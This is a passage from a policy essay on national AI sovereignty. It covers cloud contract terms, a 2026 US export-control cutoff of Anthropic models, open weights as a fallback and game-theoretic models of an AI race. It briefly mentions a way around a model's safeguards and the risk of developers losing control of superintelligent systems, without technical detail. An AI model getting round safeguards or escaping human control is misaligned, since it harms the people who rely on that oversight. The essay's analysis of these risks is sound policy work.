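The promises about data and staff are fairly strong, but those about ending the service are weaker. The 12-month notice period applies when AWS closes the whole region, so it doesn't clearly protect a single customer. The standard agreement also lets AWS end a contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which covers more than formal orders and isn't limited to European governments. Customers then don't get the 30 days for retrieving data, although the addendum's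 data-protection annex provides for the return of personal data for up to 90 days, subject to the main agreement. A ministry would probably negotiate better terms, since AWS allows separate agreements.

AWS has also moved some control to Europe. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an advisory board of five EU citizens, at least two of them unconnected to Amazon. According to ITPro's *What the new AWS European Sovereign Cloud means for enterprises*, European staff would have a copy of the source code if communications broke down. Everything needed to maintain the service would then be in Europe, but Amazon's employees would hold it. European engineers gain experience of running a very large cloud, though the ministry that pays for it may gain hardly any.

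AWS offers customers in Britain an addendum with a defined process for switching providers and credits to cover the cost of moving data out. This is useful, but applications are often harder to move than data. A ministry that has built its applications around Amazon's own services will have to rebuild parts of them to switch.

A large buyer can also set its own criteria for suppliers. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. Its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) describes how it scored bidders on 48 criteria, including ownership of the technology, legal exposure and the supply chain. One of the four winners, the Belgian company Proximus, is working with S3NS, which uses Google's technology. In *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), the Commission accepts that foreign technology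 can meet the minimum standard if it is operated under strict enough rules.

### Contractors have built states before

Buying from companies doesn't have to weaken a state. The rulers Tilly describes commissioned privateers and hired bandits to fight their wars before they had large standing forces. England's kings leased the collection of customs duties to private financiers until 1671, when the crown put its own commissioners in charge. France still relied on private tax collectors in 1789. A supporter of the state-making theory would hope that states follow roughly England's path with AI, using contractors first and then taking over the work.

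Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, see a less encouraging precedent for sovereignty as a service in the "build-operate-transfer" schemes that European powers used to extend their influence in the nineteenth century. A private company built a railway or port abroad, ran it for a time and was then supposed to hand it over. The older schemes were arguably more generous in one respect, because a cloud subscription usually has no date on which the customer takes over.

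Yew and colleagues also note that the US Department of Defense once owned the software it used and now pays subscriptions for products from companies such as Palantir. So even the state that Wang rates highest has moved from owning software towards renting it. The United States can accept this more easily than most states can, because its suppliers are American companies subject to American law.

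### Terms that matter, and who can get them

Owning the hardware helps a government less than it seems to, because hardware quickly becomes outdated. Who owns the supplier can matter more. Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer of language models, agreed this year to join the Canadian company Cohere. A government that relies on a domestic firm should therefore have the right to end the contract or object if the firm's ownership changes. The EU's gigafactory tender, *CfT AIGF Tender Specifications V1* (2026), includes a form for declaring ownership control.

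Local operators build state capacity if they understand the system well enough to change it and work either for the government or for a company the government could replace. Audit rights matter for a similar reason, since officials learn much more from testing the system than from reading a report by an auditor the supplier chose.

Portability probably matters most, since the other rights are hard to use without it. A ministry may own its machines and have a year's notice of termination, but if its software runs only on one company's chips or cloud, it will probably renew the contract. Its engineers can reduce this dependence by choosing open-weight models and maintaining code that runs on chips from at least two makers. This costs money from the start but helps only when the government wants to leave or bargain over the price.

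Governments can't always get the terms they want. South Korea planned a National AI Computing Center in which the state would hold 51 per cent and half the chips would be Korean designs by 2030. If the venture closed, the private partners would have to buy out the government's share with interest. Two tenders in 2025 attracted no bidders. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* reports that the government then cut its stake and dropped both the buyout clause and the rule on Korean chips.

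A group led by Samsung SDS won the contract in May 2026, according to MLex's *Samsung SDS-led group selected for South Korea's national AI computing center* (2026). Public money makes up 116 billion of the first 400 billion won. One member of the group is Naver, which the same ministry had eliminated from the national model competition four months earlier. The ministry could be strict in the competition because companies wanted the free chips and the prestige, but it needed their money for the computing centre, so they could hold out for better terms.

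Nvidia benefits either way. NVIDIA (2025) announced that the Korean government would deploy more than 50,000 Nvidia chips in the centre and at Korean cloud companies. Nvidia is also becoming an investor, and will put $1 billion into a $10 billion expansion of Naver's data centre in Sejong, according to AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory*, a company press release.

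## What can a supplier government cut off, and what keeps working?

Even a contract that protects a government against its supplier can't stop the supplier's own government from cutting off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to the American AI company Anthropic, and within hours no customer anywhere could use its two newest models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes this as the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The public cutoff lasted nineteen days, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout.

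### How dependence becomes power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) described this kind of power before anyone applied the idea to AI. It treats the world economy as a set of networks in which each bank, company or computer is a node, and new nodes tend to connect to those that already have the most connections. A bank wants the messaging service that other banks use, so most banks arrange their international transfers through SWIFT. SWIFT wasn't built for coercion, but once a few hubs carry most of the traffic, leaving them is hard, and a state with legal authority over the hubs can use them against others.

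A state that controls a hub can use it to watch others. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. When Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, its military planners could see where strategic goods were going. A state can also shut others out of the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. When Donald Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some with no presence in the United States. Those firms had to take them seriously because of America's central place in world finance.

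A state with a hub on its territory also needs institutions that can give the hub orders before it can cut off another country. The United States and its allies had such institutions for SWIFT, so they could both monitor other countries and exclude them. American officials could also get information from internet companies, but they had no legal means to make those companies cut off another country.

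Older liberal theories were more optimistic, with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expecting dependence to run in several directions and new hubs to appear over time. Farrell and Newman reply that established networks are hard to leave in the short and medium term because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, apply the theory to AI, but note that the hub is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them rather than a network. A hospital that loses one AI model can do most of the same work with another, whereas a bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with other banks. American power over AI models therefore comes mainly from the US government's authority over so many of the best suppliers. A good model from another country would weaken that power much faster than a rival messaging service could weaken SWIFT.

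Hosted access also creates a panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5, one of the two models, for 30 days to detect misuse. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves a record of foreign customers' use with a company under American law. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't send the developer any data.

### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations through a programme for defending software. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through this programme, according to Fortune (2026).

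Under the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, Americans included. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access.

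Officials had learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards and worried that attackers could use the model against other people's software. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the danger grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. The motive is also disputed. Tech Policy Press mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the report has only one source.

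On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, restoring access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Partners abroad still had no access. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

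Anthropic's concessions included a stricter filter, which also blocks more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a share of its computing power for government research.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter, by contrast, covered every foreign national in the world.

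Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Those services may well want a model that is good at hacking, but that doesn't explain why civilians in Canada should need a licence to use it.

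Lawyers also doubted whether using a model counts as exporting it. With hosted access, a user abroad gets answers, but the model's weights stay on the company's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover such access.

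Commerce's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so some of the technology does leave the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished version that a computer runs, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exempts finished programs. If that possibility doesn't make a finished program a controlled release, the article argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model one.

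Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority plausible but unsettled. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item. But that would justify blocking only those answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch such answers, which was the point in dispute.

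A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts made little difference to other governments. Under Farrell and Newman's theory, a state needs institutions that can give a hub orders. In June a doubtful legal power was enough, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a court would have needed much longer to rule. A favorable American court ruling months later would do little to help a European ministry that had already lost access to a model.

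### OpenAI holds back a model without an order

The government got much of the same result from OpenAI with a request. Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

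OpenAI agreed and announced the limited release on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback. The first release was limited to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, said it should not become the long-term default, and planned a general release within weeks.

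An informal request may be harder for a foreign customer to deal with than an order. Anthropic's customers could challenge a licence requirement in court, but a request has no published criteria and no appeal, and a customer abroad may never learn that officials considered its name. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the system an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules.

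The American state probably gained more from these weeks than any of the states it cut off. It had promises of earlier access to Anthropic's models and more help testing them, which is informational capacity in Wang's sense. It had also shown that it could stop a product within hours, although it had no settled procedure for deciding when to do so. In Mann's terms, the letter was close to despotic power, because officials acted without routine negotiation, while regular testing with the companies' help would be infrastructural power.

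### What other governments said, and what they did

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the letter. The policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune that the members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". Emmanuel Macron urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American firms could lose value if they switched off access, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks on giving Europeans access through trusted partners. The European Commission said the measures should not discriminate against partners.

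These were statements, and European policy changed much less. The EU had already proposed its laws on cloud computing and chips, and *Fable 5* (Szczepanski, 2026) notes that the Commission had presented its technology sovereignty package only days before the cutoff, so the package can't have been a response. The cutoff may still help it pass. Euronews (2026) found European governments far from united on how much to do or spend.

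*Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that advisers to Andy Burnham, who has since become Britain's prime minister, were working on a strategy to reduce the country's dependence on large American technology companies. The strategy was still a proposal at the time.

The best evidence of a policy change comes from India. Gupta (2026) reports in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that the IT ministry began building its own capability to test critical software and security systems instead of waiting for access to Mythos. This is close to what Wang's theory predicts, since outside pressure led a government to build informational capacity. The ministry also started with a specific job it had expected a foreign model to do, which is more promising than a general commitment to sovereignty.

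Others in India debated how to respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* lists proposals for an annual fund of 500 billion rupees, about $5 billion, and for wider use of open-source and Chinese models. Other business leaders, including Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, argued that India should concentrate on applications, Outlook Business reported. By 25 June, Fable had been offline for thirteen days. That day, the Times of India carried an assurance from Indian officials that the United States would not abruptly deny the country access to AI, according to OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026).

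### Chips changed Emirati policy

American controls on chips have had a clearer effect on other governments' policies than the June letter. The United Arab Emirates first tried to build its AI sector with both American and Chinese help. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports to the country because of its close ties to Chinese technology firms. Joshi recounts that the Emirates then cut back on Chinese technology, worked more closely with American companies and aligned its security standards with Washington's. The country kept several important Chinese partnerships but mostly replaced its reliance on Beijing with reliance on Washington.

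The pressure probably worked because the Emirates knew what the United States wanted and could expect chips in return. The June letter contained no demands on foreign governments, so they could not get Fable back by making concessions. The Emirates also gained some bargaining power from the deal by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms.

Supplier governments' control over chips may not last, however. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to a growing grey market, gaps in enforcement and better algorithms that need fewer chips. Smuggling probably helps secretive buyers more than public programmes, because a government that wants 10,000 chips with a warranty would struggle to get them from smugglers.

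### China could restrict its models too

Like the United States, China has export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it could use them to restrict future generations of its companies' models, for example if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. Governments that use Chinese open-weight models to protect themselves against US restrictions would therefore still depend on the Chinese government for access to newer models.

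If China kept its companies from publishing new weights, the copies that people had already downloaded would still run, but nobody abroad would get newer versions. The harm would probably be slower than that from the American letter, which stopped people from using models on the supplier's machines.

### A cutoff, layer by layer

The June order was mild compared with what a supplier government could do. Suppose a country's ministries use an American model over the internet for most of their AI work. They also rent some computing from an American cloud company and own 1,000 American chips, which run a downloaded open-weight model. The American government then bans all AI exports and services to the country. Suppose also that nobody can disable the installed chips remotely.

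| Layer | First week | Two or three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power stations run as before | Little change |
| Chips | Installed chips work; new orders and support stop | Some have failed, and the rest are slow by current standards |
| Cloud | Rented machines become unavailable | Local or other foreign suppliers fill part of the gap |
| Data | Local copies are safe; data held only in the American cloud may be out of reach | Ministries have rebuilt some records and lost others |
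| Hosted model | Access ends at once | Still unavailable |
| Downloaded model | Works as before | Works as before, but newer models are better |
| Applications | Those built on the hosted model stop | Engineers have moved the important ones to other models |

In the first week after a cutoff, the main problem is probably a shortage of computing capacity. If the ministries' own chips had been handling a tenth of their AI work, demand on those chips could rise as much as tenfold. Officials then have to decide which uses come first, and a hospital that uses AI to sort urgent cases should come before an office that uses it to write speeches. Ranking these uses in advance would help a government much more than buying a few hundred more chips.

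A larger downloaded model also needs more chips to run. At one byte per parameter, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes just to load, or the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Switzerland's Apertus would fit on one. A government with 1,000 chips could run either model, but it could run far more copies of Apertus, which may be the better choice for translating letters.

Over the following years, the chips wear out. If 5 per cent fail each year and the country can't replace them, 857 of the original 1,000 are left after three years. Security updates and some software licences also stop, so local engineers have to maintain more of the system themselves. How well they manage depends partly on whether they ran the machines before the cutoff or watched a supplier do it.

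Research partly compensates for this loss, because a ban on products does not stop people from reading published papers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate from 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a model takes an amount $C_0$ of computing to train today, an equally good one will take

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

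after $t$ months. After two years that is an eighth as much. The country could therefore train better models on its ageing chips than it could have trained when they were new, if it kept its researchers. It would still fall behind rivals that have both the new methods and the new chips.

### Open weights as insurance

A downloaded model is the cheapest protection against a cutoff, and no government can recall the file, but the copy has to be usable. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights of models they have lawfully obtained, along with the machines to run them, instead of relying on a download site to stay available. Their reason is that open models have become political too. In July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and groups of American companies publicly defended open models. A country that depends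 on American goodwill for its chips may find it hard to ignore a request to stop using Chinese models.

Open models also bring risks. Users can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights, and attackers can download the same model as defenders. An open fallback may also be less capable. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

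American restrictions can make this problem worse. The Center for Data Innovation argues that if other models can already do what officials fear, restricting an American one brings no security benefit and pushes users towards models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off. This is a strong objection to the June order if Anthropic was right about what other models could do, but a weaker one to controls on a model far ahead of every alternative.

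### Building a fallback or trusting the supplier

Satellite navigation is a precedent for paying to avoid dependence on an ally. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although most of its governments were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a supplier's assurances are never fully credible. They may be right, but copying Galileo would be a poor plan for most countries because leading AI systems become outdated much sooner than navigation systems do.

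The choice resembles buying insurance. Suppose that $p$ is the chance of a serious cutoff in a given year, $L$ is the loss it would cause, $s$ is the share of that loss a domestic system would prevent, and $c$ is the system's yearly cost. On this basis alone, the system is worth buying if

$$p \times s \times L > c$$

Suppose a cutoff would cost a country $5 billion. A modest fallback, with enough chips to run open models for essential services, might cost $100 million a year and prevent 40 per cent of the loss. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 5 per cent. Trying to match the frontier might cost $4 billion a year and prevent 80 per cent of the loss, and would break even only if a cutoff happened every year. The $5 billion loss and the percentages prevented are invented, but the costs of the two programmes are roughly realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that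 domestic capacity for running models costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a single cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. A frontier programme would probably still need imported chips, so 80 per cent may be too high.

The same arithmetic supports those who would rather have predictable access. If a reliable promise reduced the yearly chance of a cutoff from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, even the modest fallback would no longer be worth the money as insurance, though it might still be useful for confidential work. The United States would also give up little by making such a promise, since its AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and have an interest in keeping those customers.

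A customer government can't produce this predictability by itself. It can negotiate guarantees, but the June order took effect before any ally could invoke one. American officials would have to limit their own discretion, for example by giving notice, exempting allies or publishing the criteria they use. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write proper standards and a defined process. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step, in which Commerce would use its existing rules to publish a control that sets out the technical features that worry it. Foreign governments would then know which models were at risk, and could use those models only for work that can tolerate interruptions.

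## In what sense are states racing, and what makes a race dangerous?

The phrase "AI race" covers at least four contests. Politicians would say India joined the race when its IT ministry stopped waiting for an American model and began building its own security tests, though the ministry wasn't trying to overtake Anthropic. Only the rivalry between the United States and China over frontier models carries the dangers people usually have in mind when they compare AI to nuclear weapons.

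### Four contests

| Contest | What winning means | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China at the frontier | Lasting military and economic superiority, or a world that mostly uses your technology | They lose security, or customers |
| Followers seeking insurance | Essential services keep running after a supplier cuts off access | Nothing much; several countries can win |
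| Regional leadership | Neighbours use your models, companies and data centres | They lose some business, talent and influence |
| Bidding for investment | A company builds its data centre in your country | They lose the project and keep the subsidy |

Americans disagree about what it would mean to beat China. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Researchers call the extreme version, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, a decisive strategic advantage. But David Sacks, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, thinks the United States wins if the world "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Companies can gain or lose market share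 every year, so a lead of this kind would not end the contest as a decisive advantage would.

According to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, most other governments seek "AI agency" more than self-sufficiency, and combine guaranteed access to foreign models with cheaper domestic ones as insurance in case the guarantee fails. They also look for something to bargain with, such as critical minerals or a large market, though a country may only be able to threaten to withhold these once before suppliers find alternatives. This is hardly a race, because a backup system in Canada doesn't make Switzerland's work any less well, although both countries may wait longer for chips.

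Wang expects regional technological powers to rise alongside the United States and China. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both want to be the Gulf's AI centre, and each has an Arabic model, ALLaM in Saudi Arabia and Jais in the Emirates. It is unclear how much they are reacting to each other, since both also want income from outside the oil industry. Contests within a language community are fairly mild because the losers can often use the winner's models. A Saudi ministry could download Jais, just as Malaysia can use Singapore's models for Southeast Asian languages.

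Governments without large domestic AI companies also compete to attract foreign ones. The winner usually provides land, cheap electricity or public money, and the main danger is paying too much, as cities do for football stadiums.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up in a race that neither wants. Suppose the United States builds a large data centre to find weaknesses in its own networks before attackers do. Chinese officials know that the same computers could find weaknesses in Chinese networks, so they build one too. The Americans take this as proof that they were right to worry. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. Each state's efforts to make itself safer make other states feel less safe, and their response leaves everyone worse off.

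Reassuring a rival about AI is particularly hard. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count planes and missiles, but researchers can measure AI capabilities only roughly. Officials who aren't sure what AI capabilities a rival has may assume the worst, and under Wang's theory that perception alone is enough to make them build.

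Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. A country that starts a race may lose it. A race may cause a war, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. And the developers may lose control of a system much more intelligent than they are.

Some analysts doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They worry more about evidence that a rival's AI is rapidly improving itself, and about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes so many advanced chips. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) records disagreement about whether the race itself is the greatest risk. Some contributors worried more about the ambiguous period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the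 best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

Faster development increases the danger of losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Racing companies also have a reason to move staff and computers from safety research to building the next model.

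### A race between two countries, in numbers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table to set out the argument for racing. Two countries, A and B, each choose between restraint and speed. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

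If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Convincing both governments that a mutual race is dangerous doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff in a mutual race from 2 to 1. If its rival races, a country gets more from racing (1) than from holding back (0), so both countries still race and do even worse.

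The payoff that matters more is the one for racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because racing still never does worse than restraint and sometimes does better. To get a different game, the payoff has to fall below 3. Here is the original table with the payoff for racing alone reduced to 2:

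| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B restrains, A does better to restrain as well, and if B races, A should race. The countries have a coordination problem, and each needs to know what the other will do. Suppose A thinks that B will restrain with probability $p$. Restraint then brings A an average of $3p$, while racing brings 2 either way, so A should hold back if

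$$3p > 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

In this game, warnings about a mutual race do help. If the payoff from a mutual race drops to 1, A gets an average of $2p + (1-p)$ from racing and should hold back whenever $p$ is above one half.

If a mutual race were likely enough to end in human extinction, its payoff would drop below 0, and a government should hold back even if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this possibility open. Officials may consider falling behind the greater danger. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that some might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind, echoing the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

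### Is it worth winning alone?

The case for racing therefore depends on how good it would be to win. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety when the technology becomes dangerous. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires China to accept American terms rather than start a preventive war. It also requires an American government that cares a lot about safety, and they see little sign of one.

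Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a decisive lead would be easy to get. Dominating a rival might require being fifteen steps ahead rather than one, and rivals could catch up by training their models on the outputs of the leader's models or by stealing the leader's model weights. AI companies generally rate only 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of security against theft. A rival that can't catch up might sabotage the leader's data centres.

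AI that speeds up AI research could give the leader a large advantage before rivals had time to copy or steal its work. But very fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would hold the advantage. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, even though winning may not be in their interest.

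### Racing to the precipice

A country can choose any level of caution between full speed and complete restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up to win. In the model, $n$ teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The larger $\mu$ is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking.

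The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by $\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added risk for nothing. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

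$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. When $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Teams may instead know only their own capability, or everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster according to the paper's formulas when $\mu$ is 2.

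| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams generally makes a disaster more likely. Adding teams generally does too, but it can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Under those conditions only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When the importance of skill ($\mu$) is 5 and enmity ($e$) is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

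The effect of information is more surprising. Ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by $e$. A leader with a rival just behind it takes almost no precautions, whereas one that is far enough ahead can afford complete safety. (With low enmity and a small role for skill, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

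This result counts against an argument President Trump has made for speed. In September 2026 he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and was leading China "by a lot", as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. In the model, a country with a large lead has the most room to slow down. A small lead would be a better reason to hurry, and the best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones, but a small lead also makes the leader take the most risks.

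### Why the model doesn't fit followers

Most national AI programmes don't fit the model's assumptions. A team gains at most one point by giving up all precautions, so a team more than a point behind the leader can't win. Switzerland's Apertus team is in roughly this position. When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams affects the risk, so adding a team behind them doesn't change it.

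The model also assumes that finishing first matters a great deal, but the translators in Ticino lose nothing if another country finishes its AI model earlier. Enmity between states varies too. Canada may resent its dependence on American companies, but it would hardly regard their success as a disaster.

Treating countries as teams is misleading even at the frontier. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the race to AGI is mainly between "US-headquartered companies". If so, $n$ should be the number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and relations among them matter as much as those between Washington and Beijing. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary accord to address concerns about AI. If an accord led the companies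 to trust each other more, it could reduce the danger without involving China.

Followers can still cause harm, for example by putting an unreliable model in a hospital. This is a reason for good regulation, but it has little to do with who wins the race.

### An arms race without numbers

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes the physical resources behind AI in a causal loop diagram, a model in which arrows connect things that affect each other. The model starts with cabinets of chips, which need electricity and water, and adds them up into data centres and then into a country's total computing power.

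In one part of the diagram, growing demand for chips creates a shortage, which leads the government to invest in more supply. The new supply arrives after a delay and allows further growth. A country can run short of different inputs at different times, so one with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power stations. Clancy and Naugle therefore expect national AI capacity to grow fast, then slow down and level off, and they expect it to level off later in countries that can also draw on foreign resources.

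In an arms race, a government that finds a rival's AI power threatening can build up its own chips, electricity, water, data and workforce, or try to damage the rival's. In March 2026, for example, Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and debris from another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran later threatened the Stargate site in the Emirates. The data centres that the Emirates had won by bidding successfully for American investment became targets.

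The model is qualitative. Its arrows show which factors affect which, but not how strongly, and Clancy and Naugle leave a numerical simulation to future work. We therefore can't use it to predict whether an arms race would speed up or settle down, or to compare how much chips and electricity matter. Because Clancy and Naugle assume from the start that AI becomes an instrument of national power and that this leads to strategic competition, their model can't be evidence that such competition will happen.

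Clancy and Naugle also propose to measure sovereignty as the share of a country's computing power that comes from its own resources. On this measure, a country that gets half of its computing power from abroad could raise its score from 50 to 100 per cent by cancelling its foreign contracts, but this would halve its computing power. A government that raised its score this way would fall behind in the race the model describes.

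### Does talking about a race do harm?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of an AI race and of merely talking about one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *Against the new space race* adds that comparisons with the space race make technology look like a zero-sum game and pressure governments to regulate less.

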